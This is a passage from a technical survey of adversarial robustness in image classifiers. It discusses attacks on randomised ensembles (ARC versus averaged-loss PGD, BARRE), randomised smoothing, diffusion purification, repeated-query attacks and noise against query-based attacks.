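The average loss is highest when the attacker raises both pixels, which makes both classifiers less confident but fools neither. Averaged-loss PGD reaches this perturbation from any starting point, because the gradient of the average loss always points towards raising both pixels. Accuracy under this attack would be 100%, although either of the last two perturbations cuts it to 50%.

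The attack fails here because it maximises cross-entropy, which rises as a classifier loses confidence in the correct label, even if no score crosses zero and accuracy stays the same. For linear classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that each step of averaged-loss PGD is the same as a PGD step against a hypothetical classifier that the defender never uses, whose weights are a weighted average of the members' weights. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* had already noted in 2019 that an attack on the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective.

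More computation did not make averaged-loss PGD more effective. When Dbouk and Shanbhag gave it a random start, the rebuilt ensemble's measured accuracy rose from 61.1% to 62.8%, and with ten restarts it was 63.0%. Restarts normally strengthen an attack, but this one kept the perturbation with the highest average loss, which was not the one that fooled the most networks. Attacking only the first network worked better than averaged-loss PGD whenever the defender used that network at least 80% of the time.

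### The ARC attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed a new attack, called ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), that targets the networks one after another and checks the accuracy directly. Each round works as follows:

1. Take the network that the defender uses most often. Treat it as linear near the current image, and find the smallest change that would give the image another label.
2. Push the current perturbation far enough in that direction to fool the network, if it really were linear, while staying within the limits on the step and the total change.
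3. Run all the networks on the new image. Keep the new perturbation only if the ensemble's expected accuracy has not gone up.
4. Do the same for each of the other networks, in order of how often the defender uses them.

The next round starts from the resulting image and uses new linear approximations. In the two-pixel example, ARC first raises pixel 1 and lowers pixel 2, which fools A and brings accuracy down to 50%. It then tries the reverse for B. This fools B but no longer fools A, so accuracy stays at 50%.

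When the members are two-label linear classifiers that all label the image correctly, ARC is guaranteed to find an allowed perturbation that fools at least one of them, if one exists. Averaged-loss PGD has no such guarantee. ARC may not find the perturbation that fools the most members, and its guarantee does not extend to deep networks.

The table shows the effect of ARC on boosted adversarial training. The networks are ResNet-20s, except on ImageNet, where they are ResNet-18s and the budget is 4/255. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

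| Images | First network alone, PGD | First network alone, ARC | Ensemble, averaged-loss PGD | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 42.4% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 18.4% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| SVHN | 53.6% | 49.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 21.0% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's accuracy fell from 61.1% to 40.7%, below the 45.7% for the first network alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag emphasise this five-point gap, but the two figures come from different attacks. When ARC attacks both, the first network leads by only 1.7 points. The second network was still useless, because when Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probability of picking each network, the defender did best by always using the first.

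Four other network designs gave similar results on CIFAR-10. For example, a pair of ResNet-18s went from 61.6% to 47.4%, while the first network alone scored 51.7% under PGD.

ARC was also effective against networks trained to have different weaknesses. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained three ResNet-20s with DVERGE and picked among them with equal probability. Each network was about 87% accurate on PGD examples made for the others, which suggests that they shared few weaknesses. At 8/255, averaged-loss PGD left the ensemble with 43.4% accuracy, about as good as one adversarially trained network. ARC cut this to 14.9%, which means that its perturbations fooled an average of 2.6 of the three networks. The 87% figure shows that an attack on one network seldom fools another by accident, but an attacker who sets out to fool all three can usually do so.

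### A condition for two networks

The matching penny gap gives the risk of a mix once the defender has chosen the probabilities. For two networks, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out which probabilities are best. Sort the images by what the attacker can do to networks A and B within the budget, and let each $p$ be a share of the images:

- $p_1$: the attacker can fool either network, but never both with one perturbation.
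- $p_2$: the attacker can fool both with one perturbation.
- $p_3$: the attacker can fool only A.
- $p_4$: the attacker can fool only B.

On the remaining images, the attacker can fool neither network. The risk of A alone is $R_A = p_1+p_2+p_3$, and that of B alone is $R_B = p_1+p_2+p_4$. If the defender uses A with probability $q$, the risk of the mix is

$$R(q) = p_1\max(q,\,1-q) + p_2 + p_3\,q + p_4\,(1-q).$$

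In the first term, the attacker goes after whichever network the defender uses more often. The graph of $R(q)$ is two straight lines that meet at $q = 1/2$. To the right of that point its slope is $p_1 + (p_3 - p_4)$, and to the left it is $-p_1 + (p_3 - p_4)$. The lowest point is in the middle only if the line falls on the left and rises on the right, which requires $p_1$ to be larger than the difference between $p_3$ and $p_4$. Since $p_3 - p_4 = R_A - R_B$, the condition is

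$$p_1 > |R_A - R_B|.$$

If this condition holds, the best mix picks each network with probability $\tfrac12$ and has a risk of $\tfrac12(R_A + R_B - p_1)$. Otherwise, no mix has a lower risk than the better network alone.

Suppose the two networks have risks of 0.50 and 0.52, and on 10% of images the attacker can fool either network but not both at once. Mixing helps because the difference in risk, 0.02, is less than 0.10. An even mix has a risk of (0.50 + 0.52 − 0.10)/2, or 0.46, so robust accuracy rises from the better network's 50% to 54%. A defender who used the better network 90% of the time would get a risk of 0.492 and lose most of the benefit.

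Dbouk and Shanbhag, who published this result in 2023, point out that an uneven split is never the only best choice for two networks. The 80/20 and 90/10 splits that looked best for boosted adversarial training were therefore a sign that the attack was flawed. A defender with two networks needs to test only each network alone and an even mix.

The condition also explains why a weak second network makes it much harder for mixing to help. In the 2020 experiment, the first network's risk was 0.58, and the second's was 1.00 if it was as weak as in the rebuilt version. Mixing could then help only if $p_1$ was above 0.42, so nearly three-quarters of the images where the attacker could fool the first network would have to be ones where no perturbation fooled both networks.

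### Limits for larger ensembles

With three networks, the defender has ten sets of probabilities to test. The defender can use one network alone, split evenly between any two, split evenly among all three, or give one network a probability of one half and the others a quarter each. The last kind can be best when the two networks with a quarter each often fail together, since the defender then treats them almost as a single network.

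With more than three networks, the number of options grows too quickly to list them all. Dbouk and Shanbhag use a search much like Meunier and colleagues' procedure, and both rely on an optimal attack in every round. If the attack is weak, any such search can settle on the wrong probabilities, as happened in 2020.

They also worked out how good a randomised ensemble can possibly be. Number the networks from most to least robust, with risks $R_1 \le R_2 \le \dots \le R_M$. Then

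$$\min_k \frac{R_k}{k} \;\le\; \text{risk of the mix} \;\le\; R_M.$$

The lower limit describes the defender's ideal case, in which no perturbation fools two networks. If the defender picks among the first $k$ networks with equal probability, each attack then succeeds at most one time in $k$. The attacker can fool at least one of these networks on a share $R_k$ of the images, since the weakest of them fails on that share by itself. The risk is therefore at least $R_k/k$. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that uneven probabilities cannot reduce the risk below the smallest value of $R_k/k$.

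For the networks with risks of 0.50 and 0.52, the lower limit is 0.26. Adding a third network with a risk of 0.90 would not reduce it, because 0.90/3 is 0.30. The third network's risk would have to be below 0.78, which is one and a half times the second's. As a rule of thumb, Dbouk and Shanbhag suggest adding a network to $m$ others only if its risk is at most $1 + 1/m$ times that of the last one. For a second network this is a strict requirement, because a mix cannot help if the second network's risk is more than twice the first's.

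Boosted adversarial training gives one robust network and leaves the rest with a risk of 1. For $M$ networks, the lower limit on the ensemble's risk is then the smaller of $R_1$ and $1/M$, so the ensemble can beat its first network only if $M$ is greater than $1/R_1$. Dbouk and Shanbhag say the 2020 method violates this requirement. With two networks, it does so when the first is right on more than half the images under attack. For example, their ResNet-20 trained against perturbations of limited Euclidean length had a risk of 0.376, so it needed at least two partners, but the method gave it one.

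The risk of 0.58 in the 2020 experiment is high enough for two networks to meet the requirement, but the reported accuracy of 55% under attack then breaks the limit. With risks of 0.58 and 1, no mix can have a risk below 0.50, so accuracy under attack could not exceed 50%.

The upper limit is more reassuring because it means a randomised ensemble is never worse than its worst member. Averaging the networks' scores does not guarantee this. Suppose two cat pictures are equally common, and network A gives the first a score of +1 and the second −3, while B gives them −3 and +1. Each network is right about one picture. The average score is −1 for both, so the averaged classifier is always wrong, while picking A or B at random is right half the time. This is a worst case, and averaging usually does much better.

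### Networks trained for random choice

The theory suggests that every network in the ensemble should be robust by itself. The simplest way to do this is to train several networks adversarially from different random starting weights. Dbouk and Shanbhag first tried it in 2022 with eight ResNet-20s and perturbations of limited Euclidean length. Each network was about 62% accurate under attack, and picking one of the eight at random raised that by less than three percentage points.

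In 2023 they proposed BARRE (Boosting Algorithm for Robust Randomized Ensembles), which trains the networks one after another. The first gets ordinary adversarial training. Each later network starts from the weights of the one before and trains on examples made against the whole ensemble, including itself. Every ten passes through the data, the search described above updates the probabilities. Boosted adversarial training trained the second network only on examples made against the first, so the second learned nothing about resisting attacks on itself.

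The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. MRBoost trains voting ensembles, but Dbouk and Shanbhag used the networks one at a time in this test. The ensembles have five networks, or four for ResNet-18. All robust accuracies are against a slightly stronger version of ARC that visits the networks in random order.

| Training method | ResNet-20, clean | ResNet-20, robust | MobileNetV1, robust | ResNet-18, robust |
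|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, adversarial training | 73.2% | 42.0% | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Different random starts | 73.9% | 45.8% | 49.6% | 51.4% |
| MRBoost, one picked at random | 75.9% | 46.7% | 48.9% | 51.8% |
| BARRE | 76.3% | 47.4% | 49.9% | 52.1% |

These gains persist under an attack designed for randomised ensembles, unlike the gains from boosted adversarial training. With so few networks, a tester can also run all of them on each adversarial example and compute the expected accuracy exactly, so the result doesn't depend on lucky draws.

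Most of BARRE's improvement comes from the different random starts. They account for 3.8 of its 5.4 points on ResNet-20 and 3.4 of its 3.7 points on MobileNetV1, a small network designed for phones. BARRE's more elaborate training adds the remaining 1.6 points on ResNet-20 and 0.3 on MobileNetV1.

BARRE has a slight advantage over training networks from different random starts because its networks share fewer weaknesses, although they are less robust on average. The five ResNet-20s trained from different random starts are each about 42% accurate under attack, and picking among them at random adds 3.7 points to their average. BARRE's five networks get steadily weaker, from 42.0% for the first to 37.0% for the last, with an average of 39.8%, but picking among them at random adds 7.5 points.

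Both ensembles are far from their theoretical limits. If no perturbation fooled more than one of the independently trained ResNet-20s, an ensemble of five would be about 88% accurate under attack. The measured accuracy was 45.8%, only 8% of the way from 42% to 88%, so these networks share most of their weaknesses despite their different starting weights.

Surprisingly, ARC works poorly as a training attack. In a test with two ResNet-20s, Dbouk and Shanbhag trained the second on ARC examples instead of examples from a version of averaged-loss PGD. This made the ensemble more accurate on clean images but much less robust on the test set, although it was very robust on the training images. They suspect that what a network learns from ARC examples does not carry over well to new images.

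### What the defender saves

A randomised ensemble's main advantage over a voting ensemble is speed, because it runs only one network per query. Dbouk and Shanbhag compared four ResNet-20s trained with BARRE to an MRBoost ensemble of the same size, which combined the outputs of all its networks.

| | BARRE, one of four | MRBoost, all four |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 76.0% | 77.0% |
| Robust accuracy | 46.4% | 46.3% |
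| Operations per image | 81 million | 324 million |

The two are equally robust, but BARRE needs a quarter of the computation. It doesn't save memory, because the defender still has to store all four networks. Its clean accuracy is also a point lower, or 1.5 points lower with ResNet-18s.

A defender could also use the computation to run one larger network. A single MobileNetV1 with adversarial training needs 312 million operations per image and is 46.2% accurate under attack. BARRE again achieves the same robustness with about a quarter of the computation, but here its clean accuracy is three points lower.

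Training a single network better can work as well as using an ensemble. Four ResNet-18s trained with BARRE reach 52.1%, while the best-trained single networks of similar size discussed earlier reach 52.5% and 58.5% under AutoAttack. BARRE was tested with a different attack, so the 0.4-point gap between 52.1% and 52.5% means little. A defender could also combine better training with random choice, which Dbouk and Shanbhag did not test.

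Their figures also assume that the attacker gets one attempt per image. The last of BARRE's five ResNet-20s correctly classifies only 37.0% of images under attack. An attacker who can resubmit an image until the defender picks that network will succeed on the other 63.0%. Against such an attacker, the ensemble's accuracy is at most 37.0%, below the 42.0% for one adversarially trained network.

### Choosing probabilities from a table of attacks

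In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) mixed existing defences instead of training new networks. Their method, GaME, tests each attack in a set against each defence and records the accuracies in a table. It then uses linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under constraints, to find the probabilities of picking each defence that give the best accuracy against the strongest attack in the table.

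Suppose the defender has two defences, A and B, and tests two attacks on them:

| | Attack aimed at A | Attack aimed at B |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 20% | 80% |
| Defence B | 90% | 10% |

The best mix uses A 57% of the time and is 50% accurate under either of the two attacks in the table. But if a third attack leaves each defence with 40% accuracy, any mix of them will also be 40% accurate under that attack.

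On CIFAR-10, the defences included random image transformations, adversarially trained networks and several unusual network designs. The defender could also let several of them vote. The resulting mix had 96.2% clean accuracy and 63% accuracy under the worst attack tested, compared with 45% for the best single defence. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy under attack was 24.5%, compared with 11% for the best single defence. When the system could also reject an input as adversarial, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose to 82.3%, but clean accuracy dropped to 82.9%.

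The method's main limit is that Rathbun and colleagues define robustness as the lowest accuracy under any single attack in their study. The linear program gives the best answer for the table, but it can't account for attacks left out of it. The table also records averages over many images, so it assumes the attacker uses the same attack, or the same random mix of attacks, on every image. If two attacks each fooled the defence on a different half of the images, the table would show 50% for both, but an attacker who chose the right one for each image would always succeed.

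A more specific reason to doubt the 63% is that most of the defences in the mix were weak by themselves. Under the best single attack on each, two of them kept less than 2% accuracy and another kept 3.4%. Like the DVERGE ensemble, the mix relies on the attacker not finding perturbations that work on several of its members at once. Rathbun and colleagues did not test ARC, but they did test MAGE, which attacks several defences together by following a weighted sum of their gradients. MAGE adjusts the weights as it goes, which may help, but it could still miss such perturbations for the same reason that averaged-loss PGD does.

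### Later attacks on randomised ensembles

ARC is not the strongest possible attack either, as its results on SVHN show. Under ARC, the ensemble kept 52.0% accuracy, while the first network alone kept 49.0%. The second network had no robustness at all, so at a split of about 90/10, attacking one network at a time would have reduced the ensemble's accuracy to about 49%. ARC must therefore have missed some perturbations that fooled the first network.

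Small changes to ARC also affect the measured accuracy. When Dbouk and Shanbhag made it visit the networks in random order, the accuracy of every ensemble they tested fell by another 0.7 to 1.5 points. That drop is large compared with BARRE's advantage over different random starts, but small compared with the 20 points by which averaged-loss PGD had overestimated the accuracy of boosted adversarial training. Attacks that average the networks' outputs overestimate the accuracy of these newer ensembles by only about two to four points, probably because every network in them is robust, which leaves fewer easy perturbations for the attacks to miss.

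Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Lattice Climber Attack*, used a geometric analysis to define two properties that an attack on a randomised ensemble should have, effectiveness and maximality. They show that existing attacks do not have both, and propose a new attack. The BARRE results predate this attack by two years, so the 47.4% for five ResNet-20s is an upper bound that a new test could lower.

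## Is it the randomness that makes these defences robust?

Picking one of several networks at random improves robustness by a few percentage points because the attacker doesn't know which network will be used. Most other random defences also do something that doesn't require randomness, such as averaging many predictions or cleaning up the image. A tester can find out which part makes the defence robust by fixing the random choices, so that the defence handles an image the same way every time, and attacking it again.

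Lucas and colleagues tested whether randomness made three CIFAR-10 defences robust. They made each defence deterministic by resetting the random seed before every prediction, then compared how PGD performed against this version and the original. They concluded that the robustness of all three came mainly from steps that don't require randomness. This conclusion holds up well for the first two defences, but later tests cast doubt on it for the third.

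### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published the first of these defences, randomised smoothing, in 2019. It makes many copies of an image, adds separate Gaussian noise to each, classifies them with one network trained on noisy images, and returns the most common label. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies. Lucas and colleagues found that with about five or more copies, fixed noise and fresh noise gave the same accuracy under PGD. They attribute the robustness to averaging over many points near the image.

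Smoothing also comes with a certificate, a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the answer. If $f$ is the network and $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the certificate applies to the classifier

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\left[f(x+\eta) = c\right].$$

There is nothing random about $g$. For any image, each label has one exact probability, and $g$ returns the label with the highest. If that probability is $p$, and $p$ is above 1/2, then $g$ gives the same answer for every perturbation with a Euclidean length below

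$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

A perturbation moves the whole cloud of noisy copies in one direction. In the worst case for the defender, all the misclassified copies lie beyond a flat boundary in that direction. The boundary is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away from the image, so the cloud has to move that far before half of it is on the wrong side. If the errors lie anywhere else, the attacker has to move the cloud farther.

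With $\sigma = 0.25$, the guaranteed distance is 0.32 if the network labels 90% of noisy copies correctly and 0.58 if it labels 99% correctly. The standard test's budget of 8/255 allows changes of length up to 1.74. To cover that distance at $\sigma = 0.5$, the network would have to label 99.97% of noisy copies correctly, so the certificate usually doesn't cover the largest changes in the test.

The defender has to estimate $p$ from a sample. If 100 noisy copies are all classified as "cat", the defender can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 93.3%, which certifies a distance of 0.38 at $\sigma = 0.25$. If 100,000 copies all agree, the certified distance rises to 0.95. The extra copies let the defender prove more about $g$ without making it more robust.

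The estimate is valid only if the noise is independent of the image. Lucas and colleagues point out that a fixed seed known to the attacker breaks this condition, because the attacker can search for an image that the classifier gets wrong under those particular noise patterns. The certificate then no longer holds, yet PGD did no better in their experiment when it could use the known noise. The theorems described earlier show that a large enough set of stored draws can safely replace random ones. Five copies are far fewer than those theorems require, so a better attack might still find a difference.

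The second defence in the study uses an energy-based model, a classifier that also scores how typical an image is of its training data. The defence adds noise to the image, adjusts it in small steps to make it more typical, and then classifies it. Replacing the random noise with fixed noise made almost no difference at any of the four perturbation sizes tested, whether the defence used one, two or five noisy copies.

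### Diffusion purification

The third defence was DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022. It relies on a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images a little at a time and best known for generating pictures. DiffPure adds enough noise to an image to drown out a small perturbation, uses the diffusion model to remove the noise, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

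With one noise pattern for every image, DiffPure was 67% accurate under attack. Its accuracy rose to 83% when it alternated between two patterns, and three patterns were enough to match the 88% it reached with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues emphasise that most of the robustness remains without randomness, since 67% is about three-quarters of 88%.

The same figures can also support the opposite view, since 21 points of accuracy did disappear. They also suggest that the attack on the random versions was weak. An attacker facing two patterns can attack only one of them, which fools the defence on 33% of images at least half the time and leaves at most 83.5% accuracy. With three patterns, the same approach leaves at most 89%. The measured 83% and 88% are about what an attacker would get by fooling one pattern and having no effect on the rest. An attacker who knew all the patterns could probably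 do better by averaging over them. The 88% is also close to DiffPure's accuracy on clean images, which was about 90% in later tests.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* that randomness is the main source of DiffPure's robustness. They tested attackers who knew different parts of the noise. One version of the defence used noise both when blurring the image and when cleaning it. It kept much of its robustness against an attacker who knew only the blurring noise, but lost most of it when the attacker knew both. Another version used noise only when blurring, and an attacker who knew that noise defeated it almost completely.

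Lucas and colleagues may have found so much robustness with a fixed seed because DiffPure was still partly random. They describe the initial noise as its only random component, but its cleaning steps also add noise, which their seed may not have controlled.

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, held the noise fixed in both stages. Their purifier was 86% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, and its accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 is in the table.

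| Noise | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh every time | PGD | 71.9% |
| Fresh every time | PGD with EOT | 59.3% |
| One fixed pattern for the attack, another for the test | PGD | 77.4% |
| The same fixed pattern for both | PGD | 23.7% |

The remaining 23.7% comes from the purification itself. When the noise is fixed, purification brings slightly different versions of the same image closer together, so a perturbation has less effect by the time it reaches the classifier. The radius of a set of such versions shrank from 1.00 to 0.24 with fixed noise, but grew to 3.28 with fresh noise. Purification doesn't restore the original image. On average, an attacked image was 1.08 away from the clean one in Euclidean distance before purification and 3.64 away afterwards. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also found that purifiers seldom reverse a perturbation and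 more often smooth it out.

Yuezhang and Wei attribute the whole gap between fixed and fresh noise to gradient masking. Masking probably explains some of it, but part of the gap would remain even against a perfect attacker. In the game with networks A and B, an attacker who sees the coin always wins, while one who doesn't wins half the time, however good the gradients are. An attacker who knows the noise can tailor the perturbation to it, so accuracy against a perfect attacker of this kind is a lower bound on accuracy with fresh noise. Accuracy under the best averaged attack is an upper bound. For this purifier, the true accuracy for a single try is below 59.3%, and how far below depends on attacks that nobody had run.

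### Stronger attacks on purification

Purification is hard to attack because the gradient has to pass through dozens of cleaning steps, which takes a lot of memory. Early tests therefore used approximate gradients. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) questioned this practice and recommended exact gradients averaged over many draws. *ADBM* (2024) took the same approach. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found errors in earlier programs meant to compute exact gradients, including rounding differences between the forward and backward passes.

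| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Designers' test with AutoAttack | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues, one draw per finished example | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority of ten draws | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, every one of ten draws right | 17.19% |

The classifiers and attack settings differ between rows. The last two rows also favour the attacker, because Kassis and colleagues checked ten draws at every step of the attack and stopped at the first success, which gave an attack of up to 100 steps many chances at a lucky draw. Even so, the results undermine most of the original claim. With a majority vote, DiffPure scores below the 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network on RobustBench, although a gap of this size is uncertain with only 256 test images.

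BPDA works much less well here than it did on stochastic activation pruning, leaving the majority vote with 72.27% accuracy. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that BPDA usually approximates the defence with a function that returns its input unchanged, whereas a diffusion purifier alters even clean images substantially. A tester relying on BPDA would have measured almost the same robustness that the designers reported.

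Researchers disagree about whether purification needs specially designed attacks. *DiffAttack* (2023) is designed to push the image off course at intermediate cleaning steps. Wang, Fu and colleagues argue in *DiffHammer* (2024) that the gradients EOT averages partly cancel because different draws have incompatible weaknesses. Their attack gives more weight to draws that the same perturbation can fool. When Kassis and colleagues reran both attacks with corrected gradients, neither was clearly better against DiffPure than an ordinary attack. Under the majority vote, DiffHammer fooled the defence on three more of the 256 images than the ordinary attack did, and DiffAttack on no more.

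Kassis and colleagues also tried smooth changes that spread over neighbouring pixels, which noise does not easily mask. DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 purified copies. This result is not comparable with the others because a measure of visual similarity limited the changes instead of the 8/255 budget. Combining DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier left only 0.78%, so the result does not show a weakness peculiar to purification. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for two standard purifiers under the same kind of attack and much better results for its own method, which adjusts the image by optimisation.

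### When the network learns to ignore the noise

A network that has never seen heavily altered images makes many mistakes on them, so designers usually retrain it on images with the same kind of random changes that the defence makes. Gao and colleagues argue that this retraining removes the protection. If the network gives the same answer whatever the random change, attacking it is no harder than attacking the network without the defence.

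They illustrate this with two classes of numbers, one centred on −1 and the other on +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. Without the defence, the best classifier goes by the number's sign. The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1, which shifts and blurs the inputs. Retraining moves the classifier's boundary to correct for the shift, and voting over many draws then removes the blur. The table gives their formulas' results for an attacker who can move each input by 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1.

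| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift, no retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues define robustness by the last column, and prove that in this setting it falls steadily as the classifier learns to ignore the random change. The middle column is stronger evidence against the defence, because it shows that adding randomness never raises accuracy under attack in this example. Randomness makes the classifier get more inputs wrong even without an attack, and the last column excludes those inputs.

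Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern on Imagenette. They applied up to six of BaRT's random transformations to each image. Retraining brought clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack then succeeded on nearly every image. They also tested added Gaussian noise, which smoothing uses. With strong noise and no retraining, an attacker could hardly ever force a chosen wrong label, but retraining the network to handle the noise made this much easier.

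This does not undermine smoothing's certificate, which measures how stable the averaged classifier is. The certificate depends on the network classifying noisy copies correctly, so such training improves it. The protection that fades in these experiments came from the randomness disrupting the network's predictions. Gao and colleagues suggest that a better random defence would choose among separate sources of evidence, each sufficient for a correct answer, such as different frequency bands in a sound recording. An attacker would then have to corrupt all of them.

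### Submitting the same image again

Because the defence makes a new random draw for each query, an attacker can also submit the same image repeatedly until one attempt succeeds. If the classifier is right 95% of the time on an attacked image, the probability that it is right on all 20 independent tries is $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36, so the attacker has a 64% chance of at least one success.

Voting reduces this risk by making the answer less random. If the same classifier takes a majority vote over five fresh draws, it is right 99.9% of the time, and its chance of being right on all 20 tries rises to 98%. Some risk remains when the vote is close. Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouped the predictions into separate votes. Against repeated tries, smoothing with fresh noise was less robust than smoothing with fixed noise, even with 100 copies per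 vote.

Purification suffers more because its noise has such a large effect. Wang and colleagues found that DiffPure classified 91.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly on an average draw of the noise, but only 76.6% correctly on all ten draws. Anyone could therefore get a wrong answer on nearly a quarter of the images by submitting each one unchanged up to ten times. Under attack at 8/255, 46.3% of images were misclassified on some draws but not others. Testing each example once overstated robustness to ten submissions by 17.9 percentage points.

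Repeated tries are realistic when each one takes little effort and carries little risk, and only one has to succeed. Kassis and colleagues give spam and phishing as examples, because the filter usually keeps no record of earlier attempts. A spammer who sends one message to a thousand people gets a thousand draws with no extra effort. A login system can lock an account after several failures, which limits the attacker to perhaps ten tries. Storing past answers and reusing them for repeated images helps little, because changing one pixel by one level makes the image count as new. If the attacker has only one chance, or a failed attempt leads to arrest or a permanent ban, accuracy on a single draw is the better measure.

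### Averaging without chance

If the benefit of smoothing comes mostly from averaging, a defender might get it without any random choices. In *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) shift an image by a few pixels in various directions, run each version through the network, then realign the network's internal features and average them. Despite the word "stochastic" in the title, the version they tested uses every whole-pixel shift up to a limit, so its output for a given image is always the same.

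Lao and colleagues added this to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. When an attacker knew the method and could compute gradients through every shifted copy, 100 steps of PGD left 52.4% accuracy, compared with 46.4% for the network alone. AutoAttack examples made without allowing for the shifts were more effective and left 49.8%, compared with 44.1% for the network alone. The true gain is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because they did not report an AutoAttack result that allowed for the shifts. Still, a gain of five or six points would match the best randomised ensembles, and an attacker would gain nothing by resubmitting the same example.

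A more elaborate method did much worse under adaptive attack. "Ensemble everything everywhere" adds noise to copies of an image at several resolutions, then combines predictions from several layers of one network using a special rule. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* gives its accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images as the attack improved:

| Attack | Accuracy |
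|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Replacing the combining rule with a plain average while making the examples | 32.6% |
| Also averaging gradients over draws | 27.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% |

Replacing the combining rule lowered accuracy by 21 points, and then averaging over draws lowered it by another five. These amounts may depend on the order of the changes, but the combining rule, which is deterministic, evidently hid more adversarial examples than the noise did.

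### Randomness only during training

A defender can also use randomness only during training, as with random starting weights or ordinary dropout. Any robustness then has to come from the trained weights.

In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) got their randomness from hardware errors. They trained networks on a graphics processor running at about 0.8 volts, the lowest voltage at which training reliably finished, instead of the normal 1.03. This caused occasional arithmetic errors, nearly all in the least significant digits. After training, they ran the networks at normal voltage.

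Each network trained at low voltage had a counterpart trained at normal voltage from the same starting weights. Under 100 steps of PGD, the low-voltage networks were more accurate at every perturbation budget where either network classified anything correctly. This held for three network designs, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with ordinary and with adversarial training. The accuracy gain was noticeably smaller for MobileNetV3, the deepest of the three, possibly because deeper networks absorb small errors before they reach the output. Low voltage also cut power use by 34% to 39%.

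Omidi and colleagues call the results preliminary. They used only PGD to attack the networks, and a network's gradients can mislead PGD even without randomness at run time. Tiny arithmetic differences can also lead two training runs to different solutions, so some of the gap between any one pair of networks may be due to chance. Repeating the comparison from several sets of starting weights, with AutoAttack as well as PGD, would show whether the errors themselves help.

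## Does randomness help against attackers who can only send queries?

Randomness helps against attackers who can only submit images and read the answers, mostly by making them send more queries. These attacks depend on small differences between answers, which a little noise can hide. Lucas and colleagues argue against using randomness when the attacker knows the whole defence, but accept that it makes query attacks harder. The adversarial examples still exist, however, and an attacker who can send enough queries can usually find them.

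### Attacking with scores alone

Many online classifiers return a score for every label. An attacker can use these scores to compute the margin, which is the true label's score minus the highest score of any other label. Once the margin falls below zero, the classifier gives a wrong answer.

Some attacks use the margin to estimate a gradient. The attacker adds a faint random pattern to the image, submits the result, and checks whether the margin rose or fell. If $f(x)$ is the margin, $u_i$ is one of $n$ random patterns and $\mu$ sets their strength, the estimate is

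$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f(x+\mu u_i)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u_i.$$

Patterns that change the margin a lot get more weight in the average. The attacker then takes a PGD step in the direction that lowers the margin, and repeats the process from the new image.

Square Attack uses random search, which is simpler. It changes a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change only if the margin falls. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) tested it against a ResNet-18 with no defence. It fooled the network on every CIFAR-10 image they tested, after an average of 115 queries.

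### The price of a noisy answer

Suppose a small step changes the score by 0.001, and the defence adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each answer. The attacker compares two noisy answers, so their difference has a standard deviation of 0.014, 14 times the change in score. Averaging over $n$ pairs of queries divides this standard deviation by $\sqrt n$.

| Pairs of queries | Total queries | Standard error | Chance of mistaking a rise for a fall, or the reverse |
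|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0141 | 47% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.0045 | 41% |
| 200 | 400 | 0.0010 | 16% |
| 800 | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 2% |

It takes 200 pairs just to reduce the error to the size of the change. Doubling the noise would raise this to 800, because the number of pairs needed grows with the square of the noise.

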